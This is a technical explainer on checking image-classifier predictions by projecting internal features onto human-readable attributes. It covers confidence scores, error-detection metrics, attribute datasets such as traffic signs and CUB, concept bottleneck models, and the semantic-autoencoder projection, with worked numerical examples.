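# Using human-readable attributes to explain and sanity-check neural network predictions

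## Classifiers, internal features and attributes

Attribute-based checking is a method for examining a neural network's predictions. It translates the network's internal numbers into attributes, which are properties a person can name and judge, such as a colour, a shape or a part. It then compares these with the attributes the predicted class should have. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

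In *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) trained such a classifier on German traffic signs. It sometimes labelled an "end of no overtaking" sign as "no overtaking". Its internal numbers, translated into attributes, corresponded to a round, red, crossed-out sign with cars on it. No such sign exists, because the red "no overtaking" sign has no line through it and the crossed-out sign that ends the ban has no red. A program with a table of real signs can therefore reject the prediction without knowing the right answer, and a person reading the attributes gets a hint that something went wrong with the colour.

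### What a classifier computes

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called a feature vector. The most important one here comes from the last layer before the output. In common image models, it has several hundred entries, none of them labeled. Training adjusts these entries so that the network can tell its classes apart, but does not require any single entry to correspond to "red" or "round".

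The output layer multiplies the feature vector φ by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant for each class, which gives one score per class: z = Wφ + b. These scores, the logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest p is the prediction, and that largest value is the softmax confidence.

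A classifier's softmax confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that its prediction is right. The exponential in the softmax grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a lead of 5 gives over 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. On real digits that the same classifier got wrong, the average was 86%. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, give a simpler reason as well. Softmax confidence is by definition the largest of the outputs, so it tends to be high whether or not the answer is right. They prefer to use the probability the classifier gives to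 the true class, because the prediction is always correct when that probability exceeds one half. The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so they train a second network to estimate this probability.

Softmax confidence is misleading if taken at face value, but it is still useful because it ranks predictions fairly well, with wrong predictions tending to get lower values than right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel built their baseline on this tendency.

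A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated without helping to detect its errors. A calibrated classifier is right 40% of the time when its confidence is 40%. But a classifier with 80% accuracy that reported 80% confidence for every image would be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would not help identify which predictions were wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested popular calibration methods and found that they often made errors harder to detect, because they matched average confidence to accuracy without separating the confidence scores of correct and incorrect predictions.

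### Deciding which predictions to accept

Selective classification means accepting a prediction only when its confidence score passes a threshold. A rejected image can go to a person, a slower model or another sensor. The idea goes back to work by C. K. Chow in the 1950s. Coverage and selective risk describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted.

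*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses entropy, a measure of how widely the softmax output spreads over the classes, to decide which predictions to accept. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes and was wrong on about 7% of test images. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose an entropy threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5% with high statistical confidence. The rule accepted 85% of the test images, and 2% of those were wrong.

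A threshold is a choice, though, and comparing scores fairly means looking at many thresholds. Suppose a classifier labels 25 images, 20 correctly and 5 wrongly. Here they are from most to least confident, with C for a correct prediction and W for a wrong one:

CCCCCCCCCCCC W CCCC W CC W C W C W

A correct prediction counts as "positive" here, so accepting one is a true positive and accepting a wrong one is a false positive. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of correct predictions that the rule accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts.

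| Accept the top | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Coverage | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 48% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 17 | 16 | 1 | 68% | 94% | 80% | 20% |
| 22 | 19 | 3 | 88% | 86% | 95% | 60% |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 20 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones, which make 100 such pairs. The most confident error scores higher than 8 correct predictions, and the other errors score higher than 4, 2, 1 and 0. That makes 15 pairs in the wrong order and an AUROC of 85%. A score that ordered predictions at random would get 50%.

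The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of the correct predictions. It is the share of wrong predictions that are also accepted at that threshold. The third row of the table shows this case, with an FPR95 of 60%.

A ranking with an AUROC of 85% can still let three in five errors through. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) measured a similar gap in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, where softmax confidence on a general-purpose image model sorting photographs into 1,000 classes had an AUROC of 79% and an FPR95 of 73%. A better AUROC also does not always bring better accuracy across the range of coverages (*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, 2025), so AUROC does not settle which classifier to deploy.

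Papers on misclassification detection also differ on which outcome is "positive". *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counts correct predictions as positive, as the table does. Gogulapati counts wrong ones, reasoning that the detector's job is to find errors. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) counts errors as positive for the area under its precision-recall curve and correct predictions as positive for FPR95.

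The AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, because swapping the labels and reversing the score leaves every pair in the same order. The other measures change, sometimes greatly. For their classifier of small photographs, the area under the precision-recall curve was 100% (rounded) with correct predictions as positive and 43% with errors as positive. In the 25-image example, detecting 95% of the errors means detecting all five, and the threshold that does so also rejects 8 of the 20 correct predictions, so FPR95 is 40% instead of 60%. An FPR95 figure is therefore hard to interpret, and unsafe to compare across papers, until the reader knows which convention it uses.

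### What the feature vector might add

Softmax confidence reduces the feature vector to one number. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) work out how much information this discards. For ViT-B/16, a common image model with 768 features, a small change to the feature vector affects the confidence appreciably only if it has a component along one direction. Small changes in the other 767 directions have, to a first approximation, no effect. An unusual combination of features can therefore leave a high confidence unchanged.

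Checking a network's features does not necessarily detect errors better than checking its output. Gogulapati measured how far each image's feature vector lay from the average for its predicted class. This distance detected errors with an AUROC of 82%, against 92% for softmax confidence, and adding it to two output-based scores gave a worse result than using those two scores alone. The test used one network trained once on one dataset, and a deliberately crude distance, so it does not rule out better distances. But Shin and Kim give a reason to expect this difficulty, which is that most feature distances measure how well the classes separate, and the softmax output already reflects that. Their method first removes that part and measures what remains. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, it matched or improved on softmax confidence, with the largest gains where softmax confidence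 was weak.

Attributes computed from the same feature vector must also add information that the confidence score lacks, and whether they do has to be tested experimentally. Their one advantage over distances in a 768-dimensional space is that a person can read them.

### Attributes and the recognition of unseen classes

Researchers first built attribute representations for zero-shot learning, the task of recognising classes that have no examples in the training data. A child who has never seen a zebra can pick one out from the description "like a horse, with black and white stripes", and researchers hoped a classifier could do something similar.

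In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) started with a table compiled by the psychologist Daniel Osherson, which records how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal. They collected more than 30,000 pictures of those animals and released the result as the Animals with Attributes dataset. With their method, a system can learn "striped" from the animals it has pictures of, then recognise an animal it has never seen from that animal's row in the table.

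The method, Direct Attribute Prediction, trains a separate classifier for each attribute. For a new image x, every candidate class c gets a score from the attribute values a_1, …, a_M that the table assigns to it:

score(c) = Π_m p(a_m | x) / p(a_m)

The numerator is the attribute classifier's estimate of the probability that the image has class c's value for that attribute. The denominator is the fraction of training classes with that value, so rare attributes count for more than common ones. Suppose the classifiers give "striped" a probability of 90% and "has hooves" 80%, and that 20% of training classes are striped and 40% have hooves. A zebra, which has both, scores (0.9/0.2) × (0.8/0.4) = 9. A tiger, which is striped but has no hooves, scores (0.9/0.2) × (0.2/0.6) = 1.5, so the prediction is "zebra".

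Multiplying the terms treats the attributes as independent. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) describes this as a significant limitation, since attributes are generally correlated (most animals with hooves also eat grass). The individual attribute classifiers also make mistakes, which *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) addresses. In 2014, Direct Attribute Prediction was still the most common model for zero-shot object recognition. By the time of the survey *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), newer methods that learn a direct match between images and class descriptions had clearly overtaken it.

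Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues gave the idea a general form the same year in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009). Their classifier composes two functions, H(x) = L(S(x)). S maps the input to a point in a space where each coordinate is a property, and L finds the class whose properties, as listed in a knowledge base, lie closest to that point. If the properties are furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous and slow-moving, the entry for "dog" is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Each class must have a distinct entry.

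Palatucci and colleagues used brain scans of nine people, recorded while they thought about 60 everyday objects. Online workers answered 218 questions about each object, such as whether a person can hold it. The researchers fitted a linear map from scans to answers on 58 of the objects, then used it to tell the remaining two apart. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 70% when they replaced the 218 questions with statistics on which words occur together in text, so the choice of properties mattered.

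They also asked how many properties S can get wrong before L picks the wrong class. This depends on how close the other classes are. If the correct class is far from all others, L can still pick it after S makes several mistakes, but if another class is very close, one mistake may be enough to cause an error. The "codes" in the title refers to error-correcting codes in telecommunications, which work the same way: a message remains recoverable as long as the valid codewords are far enough apart.

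### Turning attributes on the prediction itself

In 2019, Brunner and colleagues adapted attribute-based zero-shot learning, which uses attributes to identify an unknown class, to check the class that an ordinary classifier had already predicted. They left the classifier unchanged and afterwards fitted a projection from its feature vector to the attributes. They chose the simple approach of Direct Attribute Prediction, knowing that later methods recognised unseen classes better. Those methods learned their representations partly from data and so lost the named coordinates that made the approach attractive for inspecting a network.

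As with near twins, a check for impossible combinations misses the error when misread attributes happen to match another real class, because the resulting description looks valid.

Attributes read from a network in this way can help people check a prediction, by deciding whether to accept it, and explain why the network produced it. A method that does one well may not do the other. In the traffic-sign experiment, Monte-Carlo Dropout was the best detector of errors, slightly outperforming the attribute-based score, but it gives no reasons for a prediction. It runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty.

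The reverse can happen too. Suppose a blurred "80" becomes "60" early in the network. The attributes will then read "round, red, number, 60", in full agreement with the wrong prediction. As an account of what happened inside the network this may be quite accurate, but as a check it has failed. And a check can work well on attributes that had no part in the prediction, because the projection may pick up information that is present in the feature vector and that the output layer ignores. (Concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from the attributes, are an attempt to close that gap by design.)

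Checking predictions and explaining them require different evidence. Testing a check requires only a collection of predictions known to be right or wrong, and AUROC and FPR95 summarise the result. An explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used to reach its output, and no count of detected errors can establish that. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, want their attributes to show both when a model fails and why, but the AUROC and FPR95 figures they report measure only how well the attributes detect failures.

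## Building the attribute space

An attribute check needs a list of attributes and a knowledge base, which is a table of which attributes each class has. It also needs images labelled with those attributes, because the projection from the network's features is learned from examples. The simplest way to get all three is for one person to write the table by hand.

### A hand-written table for traffic signs

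Brunner and colleagues described the 43 signs in their dataset with five attribute groups:

- Shape has 5 values, including round and triangular.
- Colour has 4, including red and blue.
- Crossed out has 2, yes and no.
- Pictogram has 29, including children, frost, "number" and none.
- Number has 9, which are the eight speed limits in the dataset and none.

Every sign has exactly one value in each group. "Speed limit 60" is round, red and not crossed out, its pictogram is a number, and the number is 60.

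Each group gets one coordinate per value, set to 1 for the value the sign has and 0 for the others. Joining the groups gives a vector with 5 + 4 + 2 + 29 + 9 = 49 coordinates, so every prototype has five ones and 44 zeros.

The table takes little work to fill in because it has only 43 rows of five entries, or 215 in all. Each training image already has a class label, so the table supplies attributes for all 39,209 training images. Asking people the same five questions about every image would take almost 200,000 answers. The attributes are also about as readable as they can be, since the table's author chose the words to be readable. But one wrong entry gives every image of that sign the wrong attribute.

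### Which confusions the table can reveal

The five groups allow 5 × 4 × 2 × 29 × 9 = 10,440 combinations, and at most 43 of them belong to a real sign. If the network's attribute readings were random, about 1 in 243 would match a real sign. Actual misreadings, however, tend to be close to the correct attributes rather than random.

Brunner and colleagues call their attribute space an error-detecting code. As in the work of Palatucci and colleagues, the important property is the distance between classes, measured here by the number of groups in which two prototypes differ. If any two prototypes differ in at least d groups, misreading up to d − 1 groups always produces an invalid combination, but misreading d groups can turn one valid sign into another.

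| Sign | Shape | Colour | Crossed out | Pictogram | Number | Groups that differ from "speed limit 60" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 60 | round | red | no | number | 60 | 0 |
| Speed limit 80 | round | red | no | number | 80 | 1 |
| No overtaking | round | red | no | cars | none | 2 |
| Children | triangular | red | no | children | none | 3 |
| End of no overtaking | round | not red | yes | cars | none | 4 |

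"No overtaking" and "end of no overtaking" differ in two attribute groups, colour and crossed out. The check caught the confusion between them because the network's features got only the colour wrong. If they had also missed the line through the sign, the attributes would have matched a real "no overtaking" sign and the check would have accepted the wrong prediction.

"Speed limit 60" and "speed limit 80" differ only in the number, so a misread number gives another valid sign. The same is true of triangular warning signs that differ only in their pictogram. The minimum distance d for the whole table is therefore 1, so the code is not guaranteed to detect even a single misreading.

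Many errors in a single attribute group are still detectable. Starting from "speed limit 60", there are 44 ways to get exactly one group wrong. Of these, 37 give an invalid combination and only 7 lead to another speed limit. Unfortunately, those 7 are the more likely errors, because a blurred 60 looks much more like an 80 than like a triangle.

The table already has some redundancy. A speed limit differs from "no overtaking" in two groups because both the pictogram and the number change. Adding a group for the first digit would put 60 and 80 two groups apart as well. But this would help only if the network sometimes predicted the number incorrectly and the first digit correctly, and a blur that makes a 6 look like an 8 would probably cause errors in both.

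An attribute check cannot detect when the classifier confuses classes with identical attributes. Without the number group, for example, all eight speed limits would share one row. Adding an attribute that separates the classes can fix this, but only if the attribute is visible in the image. Wah, Branson and colleagues note in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that some bird species, including many sparrows, look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers.

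### Labels for classes and labels for images

Attribute labels can describe a whole class ("stop signs are red") or a single image ("this stop sign has faded to pink"). The knowledge base must use class-level labels because it describes what each kind of sign should look like. The projection can be trained on either kind of label. Brunner and colleagues used the class-level labels from the table, so every stop sign is labeled red, including faded ones and ones photographed at night.

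The bird dataset, usually called CUB, shows how far the two kinds of label can differ. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wah and colleagues took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and arranged them in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each photograph separately, answering 28 questions per photograph, or about 330,000 in total.

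Most later work modifies these labels before using them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found them noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They also dropped attributes that few species have, which left 112. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the vote improves performance but can make a model less fair.

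Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were sure of raised this to just 84%, so uncertain guesses are not the main problem. They give three causes:

- The photograph may hide the attribute. A bird's legs can be out of view while the class label still states their colour.
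- The bird may differ from most of its species, often because of its sex or plumage.
- The worker may simply be wrong. Some described the body and tail of a bird when the photograph showed only its head.

In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the class label denied.

A model that described each photograph perfectly would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. Models trained on those labels score about 95%, which they can do only by inferring attributes from the species.

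Unlike class-level labels, which include attributes that the photographs of these birds don't show, image-level labels from a single worker record less than the photographs show. Saralajew and colleagues had classifiers predict the species from the workers' own labels for each photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 200 species, but the class-level table identifies every species exactly because each has its own row.

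For some tasks, only image-level labels make sense. Koh and colleagues also used 36,369 knee x-rays in which radiologists had graded ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. Two patients with equally severe arthritis can have different features, so a majority vote would erase the information a doctor wants. Labeling this way requires a radiologist to grade every image.

A possible compromise is to average the image-level labels within each class, as *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) does for several datasets. An entry of 0.7 then means that 70% of the class's images show the attribute. This keeps the variation that a majority vote discards, but it makes the distinction between valid and invalid combinations, which a simple configuration check depends on, less clear.

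### Collecting attributes from people

Animals with Attributes uses Osherson's table, which goes back to research published in 1991 and contains ratings from ten people. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the current version of the dataset, offers the table in a 32-kilobyte package, while the dataset's 37,322 photographs take up 13 gigabytes.

Those ten people judged animals rather than photographs, so some of the attributes can't be seen in an image. "Nest", for example, is short for "keeping their young in a designated, enclosed area". *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) deliberately includes more such attributes, including an animal's diet, whether a fruit is edible and how safe a vehicle is. People can understand these attributes easily, but a network can only infer them from the kind of object in the image, so they are unlikely to contradict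 its prediction and add little to a check.

That dataset also shows how poorly attribute lists carry over from one subject to another. It has separate lists for animals (123 attributes), fruits (58), vehicles (81), electronics (75) and hairstyles (22).

Researchers can also ask people which attributes matter. In *The SUN Attribute Database*, Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014) did this for scenes such as villages, canyons and shops. They showed workers two groups of pictures and asked what was present in one group and absent from the other. Two pictures per group worked best. With one, people named incidental things like a treadmill or a yellow shirt, and with many, they rarely found anything that one whole group shared and the other lacked. After more than 6,000 rounds, the researchers merged near-synonyms such as "dirt" and "soil", dropped words about beauty, and ended up with 102 attributes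 covering materials, surfaces, functions and layout.

The labels describe individual images because a class-level table cannot express variation within a class, such as whether a particular canyon has water in it. Labelling 14,340 pictures for 102 attributes three times each required more than four million labels. Workers saw 48 pictures at a time and clicked on those that had a given attribute. They earned 3 cents a task at first and later 5 cents plus a bonus, which suggests total pay was roughly $3,000 to $5,000, before fees and discarded work.

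Patterson and colleagues made workers pass a quiz, looked for people who answered suspiciously fast, and discarded over a million early labels. About 800 people took part in the first round, and 38 trusted workers completed the other two. In a sample they checked, the researchers judged about 93% of the individual labels reasonable.

That figure still allows for many missed attributes, because only 8% of the labels mark an attribute as present. If 7% of the "absent" labels are wrong, then in every 100 labels workers missed about 6 attributes and correctly marked 7. Combining several workers' answers helps. When at least two of three workers said an attribute was present, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time.

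Errors like these carry over into the models. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped attribute labels at random before training. Models trained with the usual objective became clearly worse at predicting both classes and attributes on every dataset except the animal one. A different objective made them much more resistant to the flipped labels. However, random flips are a mild test, because errors in a class-level table are systematic and repeat across every image of a class.

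### Labelling regions instead of whole images

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced the Broden dataset to find out which parts of a network respond to which attributes. Most of its images are labelled pixel by pixel, because a label such as "red" for a whole image doesn't identify which part is red. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

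The dataset merges five existing labelled datasets and adds colour labels from a program that assigns each pixel one of eleven colour names. The merged labels are ordinary English words. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports 1,197 labels, each with at least ten examples.

Ten examples is not many for training, and merging datasets leaves overlapping labels. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes a later version, Broden+, which combined near-duplicates and removed rare labels. Broden+ also removed the colours, which would make it a poor starting point for traffic signs.

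Su, Allan and Jurie (2010), in *Improving object classification using semantic attributes*, collected examples of attributes with less effort. They chose 60 attributes by hand, downloaded pictures of each from Google, and removed the wrong ones, leaving about 400 per attribute. Most of their attribute classifiers scored above 80% in tests where guessing would give 50%. Scene types were the easiest to recognise and materials such as wood the hardest.

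Both collections contain many examples of what "wood" looks like, but neither lists which classes should be made of it, so someone still has to write the table linking classes to attributes.

### Taking the table from dictionaries and the web

In *What Helps Where*, Rohrbach, Stark and colleagues tried to fill in the table without human judges. They kept the 85 animal attributes but scored each animal on each attribute automatically, by how closely the animal's name was related to the attribute word. They measured this using WordNet, a database that links over 100,000 word meanings by relations such as "is a kind of", as well as Wikipedia, web search and image search. They then used the table from each source to recognise ten kinds of animal for which the system had no training pictures.

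| Source of the table | Animals most strongly linked to "striped" | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | zebra, tiger, skunk, raccoon | 78.5% |
| Yahoo image search | zebra, skunk, tiger, Persian cat | 71.0% |
| Flickr image search | skunk, tiger, zebra, leopard | 70.1% |
| Wikipedia | zebra, skunk, tiger, chihuahua | 69.7% |
| WordNet | elephant, seal, mouse, bat | 60.5% |
| Yahoo web search | zebra, collie, dalmatian, polar bear | 60.4% |

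WordNet failed because the researchers measured relatedness by position in its "is a kind of" hierarchy. Animals and attributes sit on separate branches there, so the distance between "zebra" and "striped" means very little. Chance co-occurrences and words with two meanings, such as "seal", distorted the web search results. Image search did better, presumably because people who caption pictures mention what they can see.

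The comparison is slightly unfair to the automatic tables because the human judges worked from full descriptions, while the search engines got single words like "nest". In *Combining Language Sources and Robust Semantic Relatedness for Attribute-Based Knowledge Transfer*, Rohrbach et al. later matched the human table by combining several sources. *Recovering the Missing Link* (2016) describes a model that predicts which attributes a class has, again to avoid describing each class by hand. More recently, researchers have asked language models to write attribute lists.

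Automatically generated attribute tables take little effort to build and use ordinary words, but a wrong entry, such as one that lists the elephant as striped, is as readable as a correct one. A few such errors only lower the average score in zero-shot learning, but in an attribute check each would cause false alarms on every image of the class, so someone should read the table before using it.

An ontology like WordNet is more useful for the relations it was built to record. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Massidda and Bacciu, linked Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet. Every pixel labelled "cat" or "dog" then also counts as "carnivore" and "animal", which gave 1,177 usable labels without new annotation. Brunner and colleagues suggest Cyc, a large database of general knowledge, as another source for a table, but did not try it.

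### Where attributes are hard to state

Researchers had tested most confidence scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of small photographs of things like cats, dogs and trucks. Brunner and colleagues chose traffic signs partly because they thought it would be hard to come up with sensible attributes for either of those datasets.

Traffic signs are easier to describe with a short list of attributes than handwritten digits or pets, because people designed them to be told apart by shape, colour and symbol. Handwriting varies, and only some people write a 7 with a bar through it. Cats and dogs both have fur, four legs and a tail, and come in many of the same colours. A person can tell them apart at a glance but would struggle to write a short list of properties that distinguishes them.

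Even when an attribute list exists, people may disagree about how to apply it. The CUB attributes listed in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) include "buff belly" and "perching-like". Someone who does not watch birds may not know what a perching-like shape is or how to tell buff from yellow.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) faced this problem when it asked people to use such attributes. The study needed six that separate two species of sparrow. It left out those that seemed open to interpretation, such as the main colour of the body, and reworded the rest into phrases like "yellow eyebrow". It used only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird. These precautions are sensible for an experiment, but a deployed classifier also has to handle photographs that don't show every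 part clearly.

Even a well-written table will not fit atypical members of a class. Lecture slides from Brown University describe an early test in which a system looked for objects whose predicted attributes did not fit their known class. It reported 752 missing attributes, of which 68% really were missing, and 951 unexpected ones, of which 47% really were present. So more than half of the mismatches came from unusual objects, and the rest from misread attributes. Because the class was known in every case, a check that rejected these objects would have raised a false alarm each time.

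### Letting the data shape the attributes

Brunner and colleagues saw the need for a hand-made table as the main drawback of their method. As an alternative to Cyc, they proposed learning the attribute space from data, which they expected to improve performance but make the attributes harder to read.

Rohrbach and colleagues had already found something similar in an experiment that dropped attributes and described each unknown animal by its similarity to known ones. With relatedness scores from image search, this method reached an average AUROC of 78.8%, slightly above the 78.5% of the human attribute table and well above any automatic one. But "similar to a tiger" gives a reader much less to verify than "striped" and "has paws".

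Researchers can train the attribute layer of a concept bottleneck model only to predict attributes, or train it to help predict the class as well. Training for both goals keeps the attributes' names, but their values can drift towards whatever helps predict the class. Koh and colleagues saw little harm in this. On the birds, training for both goals at once lowered the class error from 24% to 20% compared with training for attributes first, and the attribute error stayed at about 3%.

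Saralajew and colleagues got a very different result in 2026 with a model that computed each attribute from a small patch of the image. Adding the class objective raised the share of birds that could be identified by their attribute scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered attribute accuracy from 90% to 71%. Both studies used class-level labels. The results likely differ because the network in the 2020 study saw the whole bird, so recognising the species helped it with both goals. A network limited to small patches has less opportunity to recognise the species.

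They also tested concept embedding models, which learn unnamed numbers for each attribute in addition to a readable score. Trained on image-level labels, such a model identified the right species 68% of the time, compared with 52% for a classifier that used only the readable scores, so much of its accuracy came from numbers that people can't interpret. Saralajew and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in itself, because a model with an incomplete attribute list may need other information to be accurate.

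These results support the expected trade-off for classification, but they do not show whether it holds for error detection. Brunner and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged, so readable attributes do not reduce its accuracy. They might reduce the ability to detect mistakes, but neither study measured this.

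## Projecting internal features onto attributes

For each training image, Brunner and colleagues paired the network's feature vector with the attribute vector from the table. They used these pairs to fit a linear projection, which computes each attribute as a weighted sum of the features. For example, "red" might be 0.8 times feature 12, minus 0.3 times feature 40, and so on. Computing a new image's attributes from its features takes one matrix multiplication.

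A linear map suits the last hidden layer because the output layer also computes weighted sums of its features. Training arranges these features so that the sums separate the classes, and other weighted sums can often detect properties that many classes share, such as a red border.

### Fitting the map by least squares

Let X be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors of N training images, with d features each, and let S hold the matching attribute vectors, with k coordinates each. The projection W is a k × d matrix, separate from the weights of the output layer, and WX should come close to S. Ordinary least squares picks the W with the smallest total squared error:

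min over W of ||WX − S||²

Here ||·||² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives WXXᵀ = SXᵀ, so W = SXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ whenever XXᵀ has an inverse. Each row of W depends on only one attribute's labels, so fitting 49 attributes together gives the same result as fitting them one at a time. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which keeps the solution stable when some features nearly duplicate others.

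Class-level labels limit what this map can express. If the labels come from the traffic-sign table, every column of S is one of 43 prototypes. We can then write S = PY, where P holds the prototypes and Y marks the class of each image with a single 1, and the solution becomes

W = P · YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

The part after P is the least-squares map from features to classes, so the projection in effect scores the 43 classes and adds up their prototypes, weighted by those scores. An attribute vector might be 0.7 times the "speed limit 60" prototype plus 0.4 times the "speed limit 80" prototype, minus small amounts of others. The vector adds information only where these scores differ from those of the network's output layer. They do differ, because the two maps minimise different errors, but the attributes are less independent of the class than their names suggest.

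### The semantic autoencoder

Brunner and colleagues took their projection from *Semantic Autoencoder for Zero-Shot Learning* (Kodirov, Xiang and Gong, 2017) instead of using plain least squares. Kodirov and colleagues wanted a map that still works on classes absent from the training data. The same attribute can look different in a new class, and a map fitted only to predict the attributes of the training classes tends to misplace images of new ones. They therefore also required that the attribute vector contain enough information to rebuild the features.

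An autoencoder is a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here W does the compressing and its transpose Wᵀ does the reconstructing, so there is only one matrix to learn. Ideally WX would equal S exactly, and WᵀWX would be as close as possible to X. That is hard to solve, so Kodirov and colleagues put S in place of WX in the reconstruction and turned the exact requirement into a penalty:

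min over W of ||X − WᵀS||² + λ||WX − S||²

The left term is the error in reconstructing features from attributes, and the right term is the error in predicting attributes from features. A small λ favours reconstruction, and a large λ brings the solution close to least squares.

Both terms are quadratic in W, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero. Transposing a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so the left term equals ||Xᵀ − SᵀW||². Apart from a common factor of 2, its derivative is −S(Xᵀ − SᵀW), and that of the right term is λ(WX − S)Xᵀ. Adding them, setting the sum to zero and moving everything without W to the right gives

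SSᵀW + λWXXᵀ = (1 + λ)SXᵀ

This is a Sylvester equation, AW + WB = C, which numerical software solves with the standard Bartels–Stewart algorithm. Inverting a single matrix does not solve it, because W is multiplied on the left in one term and on the right in the other. Kodirov and colleagues solved it in six lines of MATLAB.

The images enter the equation only through SSᵀ, XXᵀ and SXᵀ. Each of these matrices is a sum over images, which a program can build up one image at a time, and its size depends only on k and d. Adding images therefore lengthens only the summing step, which is quick. The time to solve the equation grows with d³, so doubling the number of features makes it about eight times slower. On the animal photographs, with 1,024 features, Kodirov and colleagues fitted their map in 1.3 seconds, compared with 16 to 1,312 seconds for three other methods.

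A case with one feature and one attribute shows how the result differs from least squares. Suppose three images have the feature values 2, 1 and 0, and the first two have the attribute. Then SSᵀ = 1 + 1 = 2, XXᵀ = 4 + 1 = 5 and SXᵀ = 2 + 1 = 3. The equation becomes 2w + 5λw = 3(1 + λ), so

w = 3(1 + λ) / (2 + 5λ)

Brunner and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which here gives w = 1.32. Least squares gives 3/5 = 0.6.

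| Feature | True attribute | Least squares | Semantic autoencoder, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoder's attribute values overshoot 1 because rebuilding a feature of 2 from an attribute of 1 takes a large weight, and the same weight is used to compute the attribute from the feature. With straight-line distance to the prototype, this overshoot would count as an error even when the attributes are right. Brunner and colleagues therefore compared the angles between attribute vectors, since scaling a vector does not change its direction.

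Comparing angles removes a stretch only if it is the same for all attributes. If only the first image in the example had the attribute, w would be 1.47, while least squares would give 0.4, so the stretch would be 3.7 times rather than 2.2. Rare attributes can therefore come out too large relative to common ones, which changes the angle.

Kodirov and colleagues tested how much reconstruction helps a model recognise ten kinds of animal absent from its training data. Ridge regression from features to attributes got 60.6% right, regression from attributes to features got 80.4%, and the autoencoder, which combines the two, got 84.7%. On birds, the figures were 41.1%, 52.4% and 61.4%. Most of the improvement on animals therefore came from learning to predict features from attributes.

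This is good evidence for zero-shot learning, but weaker evidence for attribute checks. A check deals with the classes the projection was fitted on, so generalizing to new classes matters less. Brunner and colleagues did not compare the autoencoder with least squares, a simpler method that might have done just as well on traffic signs.

### When the solution is not unique

The Sylvester equation has exactly one solution unless an eigenvalue of SSᵀ and an eigenvalue of λXXᵀ add up to zero. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, so this happens only when both are singular.

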